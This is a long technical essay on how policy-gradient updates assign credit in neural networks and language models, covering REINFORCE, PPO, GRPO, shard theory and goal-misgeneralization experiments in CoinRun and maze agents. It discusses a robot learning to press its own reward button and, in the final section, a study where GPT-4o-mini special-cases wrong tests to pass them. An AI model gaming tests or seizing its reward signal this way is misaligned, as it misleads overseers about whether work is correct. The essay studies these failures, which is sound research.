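An update uses only the action the agent took. In the two-action example, B's probability fell to 0.269 although the agent had never tried B. The update would have been the same even if B would have earned 10. An action with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of occurring at least once in 1,000 visits to the same situation, and until it occurs, its reward can't reinforce it. An untried action may still become more likely if it shares weights with a rewarded one, but its own payoff doesn't affect that change.

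Reinforcement also changes how much the agent explores. Williams gives the example of a unit that picks a number at random from a bell curve and learns the curve's centre and width. The curve narrows when a number close to the centre brings more reward than recent numbers have, and widens when a number far from the centre does. If rewards are never negative and there is no baseline, the width can shrink to zero before the centre reaches a peak in reward, and learning then stops.

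Stanford's slides illustrate the problem using a robot learning to fold a jacket. It earns a reward of 1 for a neat fold, 0.5 for a wrinkled one and 0 for anything else. In four attempts, it ignores the jacket, folds only the sleeves, flattens the jacket without folding it, and finally folds it. The first three attempts earn 0, so the update treats flattening the jacket the same as ignoring it, even though flattening might be a useful start. Without the fourth attempt, the robot would learn nothing. Skinner's shaping solves the same problem by rewarding the early steps.

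Whether Turner's robot learns to press its reward button depends on exploration. A large reward for pressing the button has no effect on a robot that never presses it, which in REINFORCE follows directly from the formula. Once the robot presses it by accident, the reward reinforces pressing. Suppose pressing has a probability of 0.01 and earns a reward of 10. With a learning rate of 1 and no baseline, a single press makes pressing again almost certain, because the reward is large and the action was rare. Learning rates in practice are far smaller, so one press would have much less effect, but it would still make pressing more likely.

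Language models learn to predict text before they receive any reward, and that training determines which answers are likely enough to appear and be reinforced.

### PPO and the size of a step

REINFORCE needs fresh samples after every update, because its formula is valid only if the current policy chose the actions. Collecting these samples takes a lot of time and computation. Engineers can reuse old samples by multiplying each one by a ratio, the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old. Over a whole episode, these ratios multiply together, and their product can become very large. If each of 100 ratios is 1.1, the product is nearly 14,000. Using a separate ratio for each step avoids this, but then nothing stops the policy from changing too much based on old data.

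Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), limits the movement. For each sampled action, training tries to increase

min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â )

where ρ is the ratio, Â is the estimated advantage, and ε is a small number that the engineer chooses. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. At the start of each round ρ is 1, and the gradient is the same as REINFORCE's with a baseline.

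Suppose ε is 0.2 and an action with a probability of 0.5 did better than expected. Under the clipped objective, this sample pushes the action's probability up only until it reaches 0.6, whereas the plain update took it to 0.731 in one step. If the action did worse than expected, the sample pushes its probability down only until it reaches 0.4. Because the formula takes the smaller of the two terms, clipping never blocks a correction. If other samples have pushed a good action's probability below 0.4, this sample still pushes it back up.

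Clipping weakens the link between the size of a reward and the strength of reinforcement. An advantage of 100 stops pushing the probability up at 0.6, just as an advantage of 1 does. Clipping also slows the reinforcement of rare actions, because the limit is relative. An action with a probability of 0.01 can gain only about 0.002 in a round before the push stops, and at 20% a round it would take 22 rounds to reach 0.5. A robot that pressed its reward button once by accident should therefore be much less likely to develop a habit of pressing it under PPO, because the press would have to keep recurring. The same limit slows the learning of rare but useful actions. Updates from other samples can still carry the probability past the limit, though.

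### GRPO and comparison within a group

PPO became the usual algorithm for training language models on human preferences. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment in language models, Zhang (2026) writes that OpenAI's InstructGPT and its successors established the method. A separate model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and its score serves as the reward. PPO normally estimates advantages using a learned value function, which in a language model estimates how well a half-written answer will turn out. Zhang notes that researchers still debate how good these estimates are.

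Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does not use that value function. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the group's average reward is the baseline. GRPO subtracts this baseline from each answer's reward, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and uses the result as the advantage in a clipped update like PPO's. DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1 on mathematical problems, with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

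Suppose the model writes eight answers, and a correct one earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The strength of reinforcement depends heavily on how many are correct:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

The same correct answer, with a reward of 1, gets about seven times as much reinforcement when it is the only success among the eight as when seven of the eight succeed. A method that occasionally solves a hard problem therefore gains much faster than one that already works most of the time. Every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage, although R1's answers to hard competition problems average about 23,000 tokens.

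Researchers still used both algorithms as reference points in 2026. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes an alternative to PPO's clipped objective, and Zhang uses GRPO as a main example of a method that gives every part of an answer the same credit. Zhang also counts 56 methods, published between January 2024 and July 2026, whose main contribution is a new way of assigning credit in language models.

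The first and last rows of the table show how exploration limits GRPO. If all eight answers fail, every advantage is 0, so the prompt reinforces nothing, however large a reward a correct answer would have earned. The advantages are also 0 if all eight succeed, so comparing them doesn't favour a sound method over a lucky guess.

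## Whether an update strengthens only the computations that were active

The policy gradient can be large even for a weight that did nothing to produce the rewarded action. People who trace values to credit assignment often say that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. Read strictly, this means that reward strengthens whatever produced the action and leaves everything else unchanged, but the policy-gradient formula implies neither of these claims.

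### A network with three hidden units

Suppose a network has three hidden units, each connected by an output weight to one unit that makes a robot grasp. The score for grasping is the sum of each hidden unit's activity times its output weight, and the probability of grasping is 1 / (1 + e^−score). The robot grasps and earns a reward of 1. The learning rate is 1, there is no baseline, and for now only the output weights can change.

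| Hidden unit | Activity | Output weight | Contribution to the score | Output weight after the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.269 |
| Bystander | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.269 |
| Silent unit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The score starts at 1, which gives a probability of 0.731. Each output weight grows by 1 − 0.731 = 0.269 times the unit's activity. This raises the score to 1.538 and the probability to 0.823.

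The slogan holds for the cause, which produced the whole score and whose weight grows, and for the silent unit, whose weight stays the same. But the bystander's output weight grows exactly as much as the cause's, even though the bystander had no effect on the grasp. After one reward, the bystander supplies about 17% of the score, an influence it did not have before. Reward can also weaken opposition to the grasp. If a fourth unit had been active with a negative output weight, the update would have moved that weight towards zero.

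The incoming weights fit the slogan more closely, at least at first. The signal that reaches a hidden unit is 0.269 times its output weight before the update. Suppose each unit has one input with activity 1, and outputs its total input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The cause's incoming weight grows by 0.269. The bystander's doesn't change because its output weight was 0, like the trash detector's at the robot's first rewarded grasp in the earlier example. The silent unit's doesn't change either, because a small change in its input would still leave it silent.

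This lasts for only one update. The bystander's output weight is now 0.269, so a second rewarded grasp changes its incoming weight too, though less than the cause's. Whether the silent unit's incoming weight changes depends on the type of unit. Many language models use smoother units, such as GELU, which respond to small changes in input even when their output is zero. GELU has a slope of one half at zero, so a silent GELU unit would gain 0.134 on its incoming weight, and the update would begin to activate a unit that had been off.

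### Turner's correction

The first version of Turner's 2022 essay described reward in policy-gradient methods as reinforcing "antecedent computations", the ones that ran before the reward arrived. In November 2022 he replaced this with the broader claim that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, which can create new computations as well as strengthen old ones.

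The edit also weakened Turner's argument that an agent which doesn't think about reward before getting any will not become a reward optimizer. He had ruled this out because credit assignment would have no reward-directed computation to strengthen. The revised essay implies only that it is unlikely, because it allows for another route. Someone may be thinking that the pizza will be rewarding while they take out their wallet with a practised movement to pay for it, and credit assignment could connect the thought and the movement into a new motive. The thought plays the role of the bystander in the three-unit network. Turner still considers this only one of many directions in which values could develop, and thinks the most direct way to become a reward optimizer is to already be making decisions for the sake of reward.

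### Why updates follow existing concepts

The weaker argument needs a reason to expect some new connections more than others. Turner's reason is that a network learns more easily along the lines of concepts it already has. Someone who already runs from wolves, and is then frightened by a bear, can learn to run from large furry animals in general. He supports this with the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how far an update made in one situation carries over to another. To calculate it, take the gradient of the action's score in each situation, multiply the two gradients weight by weight, and add up the products:

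K(s, s′) = ∇f(s) · ∇f(s′)

Here f is the score. In a network that either acts or doesn't, the update after taking the action in situation s changes the score in situation s′ by roughly α (R − b)(1 − p) K(s, s′), where p is the probability of the action in s.

Suppose one hidden unit responds to fur, one to wolves and one to bears. A wolf produces the activities 1, 1, 0 and a bear produces 1, 0, 1. If only the output weights can change, the kernel is the overlap between the activities, which is 2 for a wolf with itself and 1 for a wolf with a bear. All the output weights start at 0, so the agent flees anything with probability 0.5. When it flees a wolf and receives a reward of 1, its score for fleeing wolves rises by 0.5 × 2 = 1 and its score for fleeing bears rises by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The agent has never met a bear, but its probability of fleeing one has risen to 0.622.

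Each eigenvalue of the kernel is the factor by which the kernel scales a particular pattern of behaviour, and the agent learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster. In this example the eigenvalue is 3 for treating wolves and bears alike and 1 for treating them in opposite ways, so the agent initially learns the shared response about three times as fast as the distinction. The kernel changes as a network learns new features. Turner writes that it seems to adapt to the task, so that the network more quickly picks up behaviour similar to what it already does.

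This is a good argument that the same reward will teach different things to networks with different concepts. It supports the claim that an update strengthens only the computations that were active less well. In the example, every output weight was 0, so the fur detector did not contribute to the agent's first flight, yet it was strengthened as much as the wolf detector. The kernel also describes behaviour rather than mechanism, and it is accurate only for small steps.

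### Written reasoning and internal computation

In 2025, Turner cited as support for his view an experiment in which a model cheated more often after training only on honest solutions. One participant in the online discussion objected that this conflated two claims. One is that what a model writes on the way to its answer affects how it generalises, and the other is that the internal reason it wrote those words does too. The objector thought both were probably true, but was more confident of the first.

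The first claim follows almost directly from the update formula. A language model's written reasoning is part of its action, so an update with a positive advantage raises the probability of each token in the reasoning and the answer. This holds regardless of how the model produced the text or whether the answer depended on the reasoning.

Inside the network, the gradient follows whatever change makes those tokens more likely with the least movement of the weights, and this may not involve the computation that produced them. For example, suppose the bystander's activity in the three-unit network is 2 instead of 1. The cause still produces the entire score before the reward. The update now adds 0.538 to the bystander's output weight and 0.269 to the cause's, so the bystander adds 1.076 to the score and the cause adds 0.269. If the incoming weights change too, the cause adds 0.610, but most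 of the change in behaviour still comes from the bystander, which had nothing to do with the rewarded action.

Something similar could happen in a language model that writes "17 × 24 = 408". It may have calculated the product or recalled it, and the text would be the same. Even if the model calculated it, a weak memory of the answer may also have been active and easy to connect to the output. In that case, rewarding the answer could move the model towards recall, and the written reasoning would not reveal the change.

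### What happens in language models

Researchers can test how much an update depends on the existing network by making rewards random, and therefore uninformative. In the plain formula, the updates then average out to zero. But *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty rewards, reports that random rewards raised the MATH-500 benchmark score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards.

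One explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for only 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) tries to locate the effect by copying internal activity at chosen layers from the model after this kind of training into the model before it, then measuring how much accuracy this restores. It traces Qwen's gains to components that retrieve memorized answers, and finds no comparable local change in models that had not memorized them. On this account, the reward taught the model nothing about mathematics but made it use answers it had already memorized.

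One possible explanation is that PPO-style clipping amplifies whatever style of reasoning the model already uses most often. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that strong models improve because random labels do less damage when most of the sampled answers are correct. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping.

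*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a cleaner test. Two saved versions of an OLMo-2 model were trained on the same texts with the same random rewards, in 16 paired runs of 500 updates each, and the outcomes differed. The difference must come from the weights each version started with, much as Turner's argument from the kernel suggests. In a second experiment, one version was trained on two kinds of random-token prompt, neither of which posed a real problem. Prompts without a cue to the task brought little improvement. This fits the idea that an update acts on whatever the prompt has activated, but the experiment did not compare internal activity.

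The most direct evidence that reinforcement learning with ordinary rewards reuses existing abilities comes from Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They studied nine pairs of models, each a base model and a version of it trained to reason at length. From the reasoning models' internal activity, they identified a handful of recurring types of step, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each type, they found a vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when added to its activity. They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and the reasoning model's activity determines when to add which vector.

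For four models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid closed about 76% of the gap in accuracy between the base model and the trained one. On a set of school mathematics problems, the largest base model scored 69.5%, the hybrid 95.5% and the trained model 97.2%. On the harder MATH-500, the hybrid scored 81.8% and the trained model 95.8%. For four models trained to imitate another model's text, the hybrid closed only 11% of the gap on average. Vectors in random directions made the base model worse, so the improvement depends on the direction of the vectors.

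Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. The evidence for reuse is fairly strong, but the vectors were trained to reproduce the trained model's next words, so they were not independent of that model. The result also doesn't favour the strict claim that an update strengthens only the computations that were active. Learning when to use an ability means forming new links between situations and that ability, and comparing the model before and after training can't show whether those links came from computations that had caused the rewarded answers.

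In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) trained a small Qwen model with GRPO and, every 100 steps, identified the attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that mattered for solving competition problems. A few heads joined this set and later dropped out, and the number of new ones rose and fell with the reward. Imitation training instead added many heads, most of which stayed. Park and colleagues interpret the GRPO pattern as a search over existing pathways, in which reward determines which changes last.

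The new heads were not part of the mapped circuit before training, so GRPO did more than strengthen the heads already in it. The new heads may already have been active, though, because the mapping keeps only the strongest connections, and a head can look new when its connections become strong enough to be included. Tests of what these heads do gave mixed results. Halving the activity of one group in the original model cut its score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition, from 13.3% to 3.3%, a drop of three problems, but raised its scores on two other benchmarks.

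Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found something that looks much like the bystander. They computed a direction from the internal activity of the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on text shortly before a reasoning model backtracks. Adding this direction to the reasoning model made that model backtrack more, but adding it to the base model did not. The representation existed before training, and training gave it a new influence on behaviour. The reasoning model learned by imitation rather than from reward, but imitation uses the same gradient of log-probability, so the result shows that this kind of update can connect an existing representation to behaviour it did not previously drive. Ward and colleagues examined only one model, and the direction was often present when the model did not backtrack.

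Some evidence points to more thorough change. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning taught it to call external tools. The study used a crosscoder, a network that describes two models' activity with one dictionary of features, and reserved part of the dictionary for each model. Amplifying a single feature reserved for the trained model raised its rate of naming a correct tool by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts. When the researchers passed the base model's activity through the crosscoder, the base model sometimes named the right tool in ordinary prose but never produced the required format. This suggests that the ability to choose a tool was partly there before training, while the ability to produce the format was new.

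But the method forced those features to belong to one model only. In an ordinary crosscoder without reserved parts, the features more associated with the trained model did not form a separate group. Passing the trained model's activity through the crosscoder also raised its rate of correct tool use from 19% to 50%, so the measure reflects more than what reinforcement learning added. I would be cautious about calling any one feature new on this evidence.

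*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour that the base model almost never produces, provided the reward is correct and frequent enough. This is compatible with the update formula, because frequent rewards can reinforce small steps towards the full behaviour, as Skinner's shaping did with pigeons. After enough steps, the resulting computation may have little in common with anything that was active at the start.

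### A local and statistical version of the claim

Repetition removes some of the bystander's undeserved credit. In the three-unit network, the average change in an output weight in a given situation is

α p(1 − p) h (Q₁ − Q₀)

where h is the hidden unit's activity, and Q₁ and Q₀ are the average rewards for grasping and for not grasping. A unit therefore gains influence over grasping if, across the situations in which it is active, grasping tends to pay better than not grasping. Whether the unit caused the earlier grasps does not appear in the formula.

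Suppose the robot then meets a situation in which only the bystander is active and grasping earns −1. With an output weight of 0.269, the bystander makes the robot grasp with probability 0.567. If the robot grasps, the weight falls by 0.433 to −0.164, so one failure more than cancels the earlier gain. If the bystander is active only when the cause is, this correction never happens, and the two keep sharing the credit. Rewards in those situations cannot determine which of them will guide the robot when one is active without the other.

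The claim that an update strengthens only the computations that were active holds in a weaker form. A small update with a positive advantage makes the action more likely, mostly through features that were active at the time or could easily have become active. Over many updates, features gain influence if they are reliably active when the agent takes actions that do better than the alternatives. For this to happen, the agent has to try those actions, and its experience has to be varied enough to separate causes from things that merely occur alongside them. The starting network is less useful for predicting the result when updates are large or when long training changes the features themselves.

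For shard theory, this favours the prediction that values attach to what the learner was representing when the reward came, over the stronger idea that they attach only to what was controlling its behaviour. The baby's concept of juice could gain influence just by being active while a reflex caused the grabbing. Likewise, a language model's concept of reward could gain influence if it was active during rewarded answers, even if it played no part in producing them.

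## Which of several cues a trained agent ends up pursuing

When two cues always occur together in training, they share the credit for a reward, like the cause and the bystander in the three-unit network. The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well trained agents handle new levels. The character starts at the far left, the coin is at the far right, and collecting the coin is the only source of reward. "Go to the coin" and "go right" therefore earn the same reward in every level.

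### A policy with two cues

Suppose an agent can move left or right and its policy has two weights. One multiplies a coin cue c, which is 1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left. The other multiplies a constant input of 1, so it acts as a plain tendency to go right. The score for going right is

w_coin × c + w_right

and the probability of going right is 1 / (1 + e^−score). In training the coin is always on the right. Both weights start at 0, the learning rate is 1, there is no baseline, and going right earns 1. The first rewarded move adds 0.5 to each weight and the second adds 0.269, which leaves both at 0.769. The agent now goes right with probability 0.823.

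If the coin is on the left, the two weights cancel and the agent goes right half the time. Its behaviour in training depends only on the sum of the weights, and very different policies share the same sum:

| w_coin | w_right | Probability of going right, coin on the right | Probability of going right, coin on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.538 | 0 | 0.823 | 0.177 |
| 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.823 | 0.500 |
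| 0 | 1.538 | 0.823 | 0.823 |

If one cue is stronger than another, the agent can come to rely on it more. Suppose the coin is small on the screen, so its cue is only 0.5 or −0.5. Each update to the coin's weight is then half as large, and that weight is multiplied by an input half as large, so the coin contributes a quarter as much to the score as the constant does. By the time the agent goes right 98% of the time in training, it also goes right 91% of the time when the coin is on the left.

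Earlier learning can break the tie too. Suppose the coin cue is back at full strength, but the agent has already learned to follow coins in both directions, so w_coin starts at 2 and w_right at 0. Training with the coin on the right raises both weights equally, so the coin weight keeps its lead of 2. When the coin is on the left, the agent goes left 88% of the time, however long the training lasts. Weight decay, a common addition to the algorithm that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would gradually erase this lead.

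Reward itself can separate the cues only in levels where they disagree. If the agent with both weights at 0.769 meets a coin on the left, goes left and earns a reward of 1, the coin weight rises to 1.269 and the other falls to 0.269. The agent's probability of going right when the coin is on the left then drops from 0.5 to 0.269, while its behavior when the coin is on the right does not change.

### Moving the coin

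Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran this test on real networks in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used PPO to train an agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end, and then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, even though the reward function was correct throughout. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one the reward was meant to teach.

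Counting how often an agent gets the coin can fail to show whether it is pursuing the coin, because an agent that runs to the right often hits it by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent kept running to the right after passing the coin, so its small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

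Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin at random positions in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly improved the results, and a larger share helped more. The two-cue policy suggests why so few may be enough. Once an agent has mastered the usual levels, they barely change its weights, but success in a level where the cues disagree can still change them a lot. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, instead spread the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level. These agents went for coins anywhere in the level, even where they had never seen one.

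Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top-right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to that corner. They also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within larger and larger regions around the corner, and the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

One reason training can leave an agent following the wrong cue is that doing so loses little reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cues disagree in 1% of training levels, an agent that follows the wrong cue everywhere loses at most 0.01 of average return, so a training run that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may produce that agent. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, not that it is likely.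 The paper's remedy is to keep choosing levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable return, which selects levels where the cues disagree. In grid-world experiments, methods of this kind reduced misgeneralisation compared with ordinary training but did not always prevent it. They also need the reward to be correct in the rare levels where the cues disagree.

Cues other than position can also compete with the intended one. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour rather than shape. In a different game, agents earned reward for opening chests and needed a key for each one. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the proportions were reversed, the agents still went out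 of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless. Picking up a key had never earned reward, but it had regularly come before one. This is the kind of want one would expect from Pope and Turner's story about the juice pouch.

### Inside the cheese-seeking network

Behaviour alone can't show whether a misgeneralising agent has lost the intended goal or still has it alongside another. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), a project Turner supervised, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked inside one of the maze networks that Langosco's group had trained. The network has 3.5 million weights and was trained on mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares.

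When the cheese was outside the corner, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverge. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A prediction based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The network was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close to the corner, a short walk from the decision square, or close to that square in a straight line.

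Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. The effect of walking distance is weak evidence for this, since an agent with fixed desires for both cheese and corner would also prefer a shorter trip. The effect of straight-line distance would be better evidence, because a path through the maze can be long even when the cheese looks close. However, that effect was zero or slightly reversed in 4 of the 13 networks they compared. The effect of the cheese's distance from the corner appeared in all 13, and it fits shard theory's prediction that a learned desire is strongest in contexts like those where reinforcement occurred.

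About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 of 128 channels (grids of internal activity laid out like a map of the maze) that were active where the cheese was. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in other mazes. The network's preferred move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, but not entirely, by tracking the cheese.

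The layer has 32,768 activations, and setting just one of them, in one of these channels, to a high value often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the route to the corner, and moving the real cheese worked better everywhere, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. Mini and colleagues also subtracted the activity that the cheese produced, which made the network much less likely to seek it, and added activity associated with the corner, which made the corner more attractive. Doing both combined the effects. This suggests that the cheese and the corner influence the same decision and that each influence can be adjusted separately, much as shard theory describes, although adding cheese activity or subtracting corner activity had little effect.

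One network in the same series trained with the cheese only in the top-right square, and another with the cheese only in the top-right 2 × 2 squares. Neither pursued cheese outside the top-right region. Cheese there influenced only networks whose training had made its exact position matter more.

### Reflexes in a larger game

A 2025 study on the forum LessWrong, *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?*, tried something similar in Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The agent, a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps and earned rewards for achievements such as gathering materials and making tools. The study used linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the agent's next target from the network's internal activity. These probes were accurate, but no more so than probes that used only what the agent could see. Editing the internal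 activity along the directions found by the first set of probes did not redirect the agent.

Changing the weights worked better. The study trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, and then transferred the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough to make the original perform as well on the new reward as the retrained copy. Transferring the weights for two targets usually made the original pursue both.

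The study interprets these weights as reflexes tied to particular targets, like shards that activate under certain conditions, and finds no sign of a general planner that could be directed toward any goal. It rightly calls the results inconclusive. The transferred weights came from further training on the new reward, so they show that a small change can redirect the agent, but not that the original agent already had a separate drive to hunt cows.

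### What breaks the tie

Shard theorists expect the order of learning to matter. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a forum post that takes no side, defines path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training. If path dependence is high, the circuits a network learns early should survive, and a test halfway through training should reveal a lot about the final model. If it is low, later training replaces the clumsy early circuits, and runs that started differently end up alike.

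People who expect low path dependence usually think that training favours simple solutions. Langosco and colleagues lean this way in explaining their results, and expect agents to learn substitutes for the intended goal that rely on simpler features or come up more often than the reward does. Going right, for example, is simpler than pursuing a coin because the network doesn't need to recognise the coin.

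"Simple" is hard to define, however. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith complains that discussions of the topic are often vague about it, though Hubinger defines it fairly precisely as the length of the code needed to write the algorithm down. By that measure "go right" is simpler than "go to the coin", but it's not obvious whether "yellow" is simpler than "diagonal line". The preference for simplicity also depends on how engineers build the network. *Neural Redshift* (2024) examined untrained networks with random weights and found that they already strongly favour functions of a particular complexity. Common components such as ReLU units make these functions simple, but other designs can favour complex ones. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias* (2025) changes the preference by letting networks learn the shape of their units' response, and identifies tasks where the usual bias towards simplicity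 is not ideal.

Evidence from repeated runs is mixed. Langosco and colleagues got the same kind of misgeneralisation from several random starting points, as we would expect from a strong built-in bias. But a commenter on the path-dependence post pointed out that reinforcement learning runs that differ only in random seed often end up quite different. Neither observation tests whether the order of training matters.

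Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, directly tested which cues trained agents pursue. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in small mazes. Twelve agents had one goal throughout, and the other 96 went through a second stage, where the goal was a different object or, in some cases, the same one. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. Brown and Young then had every agent choose between two objects, for all 276 pairings of 24 objects.

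Features of the first goal kept some of their appeal after the second stage, even when the second goal did not share them. The update formula does not change a weight when its input is absent, so nothing in the second stage had to undo the earlier learning, and this result is not strong evidence for path dependence. The results for goals with a shared feature are stronger evidence. If a red cross followed a red ring, for example, red would gain further appeal and the cross shape would gain less than it would have without red. This resembles blocking in Kamin's rats. Reversing the order of two such goals could significantly change what the agent preferred at the end.

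Shape also generally had more influence than colour, regardless of order, and the X shape had the most. Brown and Young connect this with earlier findings about convolutional networks, the type they used. But the agent that chose the yellow gem also used a convolutional network, and it followed colour. A general preference for shape, or for whatever is simplest, would not have predicted both results.

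On this evidence, the order in which an agent learns cues and its built-in bias both affect which cue it ends up pursuing. The two-cue policy shows that an agent can still pursue a weak cue if it learned that cue first. Brown and Young also built a model with a few variables that predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of goals, so the outcome can be predictable even when history strongly affects it. A much longer second stage might still erase the effect of the first.

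### How far this supports shard theory

Turner's account predicts the main finding, that an agent can learn to pursue something other than what its reward was meant to express, but so do theories that don't involve shards. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the training-compatible goal set as all goals consistent with the rewards the agent received, and assume that the agent learns one of them. That assumption is enough to allow for an agent that runs past the coin.

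The maze network and the order effects support shard theory more specifically, but another of Brown and Young's results fits it less well. They gave each object a single score for each agent. These scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairings not used to calculate them. A fixed ranking for each agent can explain most of these choices without shards that switch on and off. However, the test mazes were all very similar, so context had little chance to matter.

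Lang notes in the comments on *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* that people sometimes claim learned values are relatively independent of the network's architecture. *Neural Redshift* makes this harder to believe, at least where the reward doesn't distinguish between several cues. None of these experiments tested the account directly. A direct test would keep the rewards and levels the same and change only what the network can represent, for instance by giving one agent a ready-made coin detector.

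## Rewarding the right answer reached for the wrong reason

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers can keep the rewarded answer fixed and vary the reasoning that leads to it. The 2025 experiment on honest solutions that Turner cited in support of his view did this. Cheating here means scoring well in an unintended way, which is called specification gaming or, in much of the literature, reward hacking.

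### Honest solutions with suspect reasoning

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini short programming problems along with the tests its code had to pass. One test in each problem was wrong. For example, one gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. A correct program fails such a test, and passing it takes a special case for that input. In the prompt, they urged the model to pass the tests even if this took special cases, and warned that it would get no reward if it failed them. Under this prompt, GPT-4o-mini cheated 28% of the time, as judged by another language model.

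The researchers then built a training set without any cheating. They sampled ten solutions to each problem and kept one at random from those the judge considered honest. Azarbal also searched the set by hand and removed two or three special cases that the judge had missed, leaving 146 solutions. One copy of GPT-4o-mini trained on these solutions with the original prompt, which urged the model to pass the tests. Another trained on the same solutions with that urging removed from the prompt. On new problems of the same kind, the first copy cheated less than before training, while the second cheated significantly more, even though every solution it had trained on was honest.

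The reasoning that preceded those solutions was sometimes suspicious. Half of the passages mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. In the example with 10, 20 and 0, the model wrote that it could build a conditional structure to get round the wrong test, but then wrote a correct program. Most passages were milder. When Azarbal read ten at random, two looked clearly suspicious, one was borderline and seven looked innocent.

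The update formula helps to explain how training on honest answers could lead to more cheating. Fine-tuning on chosen text works like REINFORCE with a multiplier of 1. If the model has two options, the average change in an option's score is proportional to its share of the training data minus the probability the model already gives it. Suppose that, without the urging, GPT-4o-mini would solve 90% of the problems honestly and state an intention to pass the tests in 10% of its reasoning. All the training solutions are honest, so the push towards honesty is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The intention appears in 32% of the training reasoning, so the push towards stating it is 0.32 − 0.1 = 0.22. If a model that has written about passing the tests is then more likely to cheat, the second push can outweigh the first. The 90% and the 10% are invented, but one reader of the post proposed the same explanation without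 numbers.

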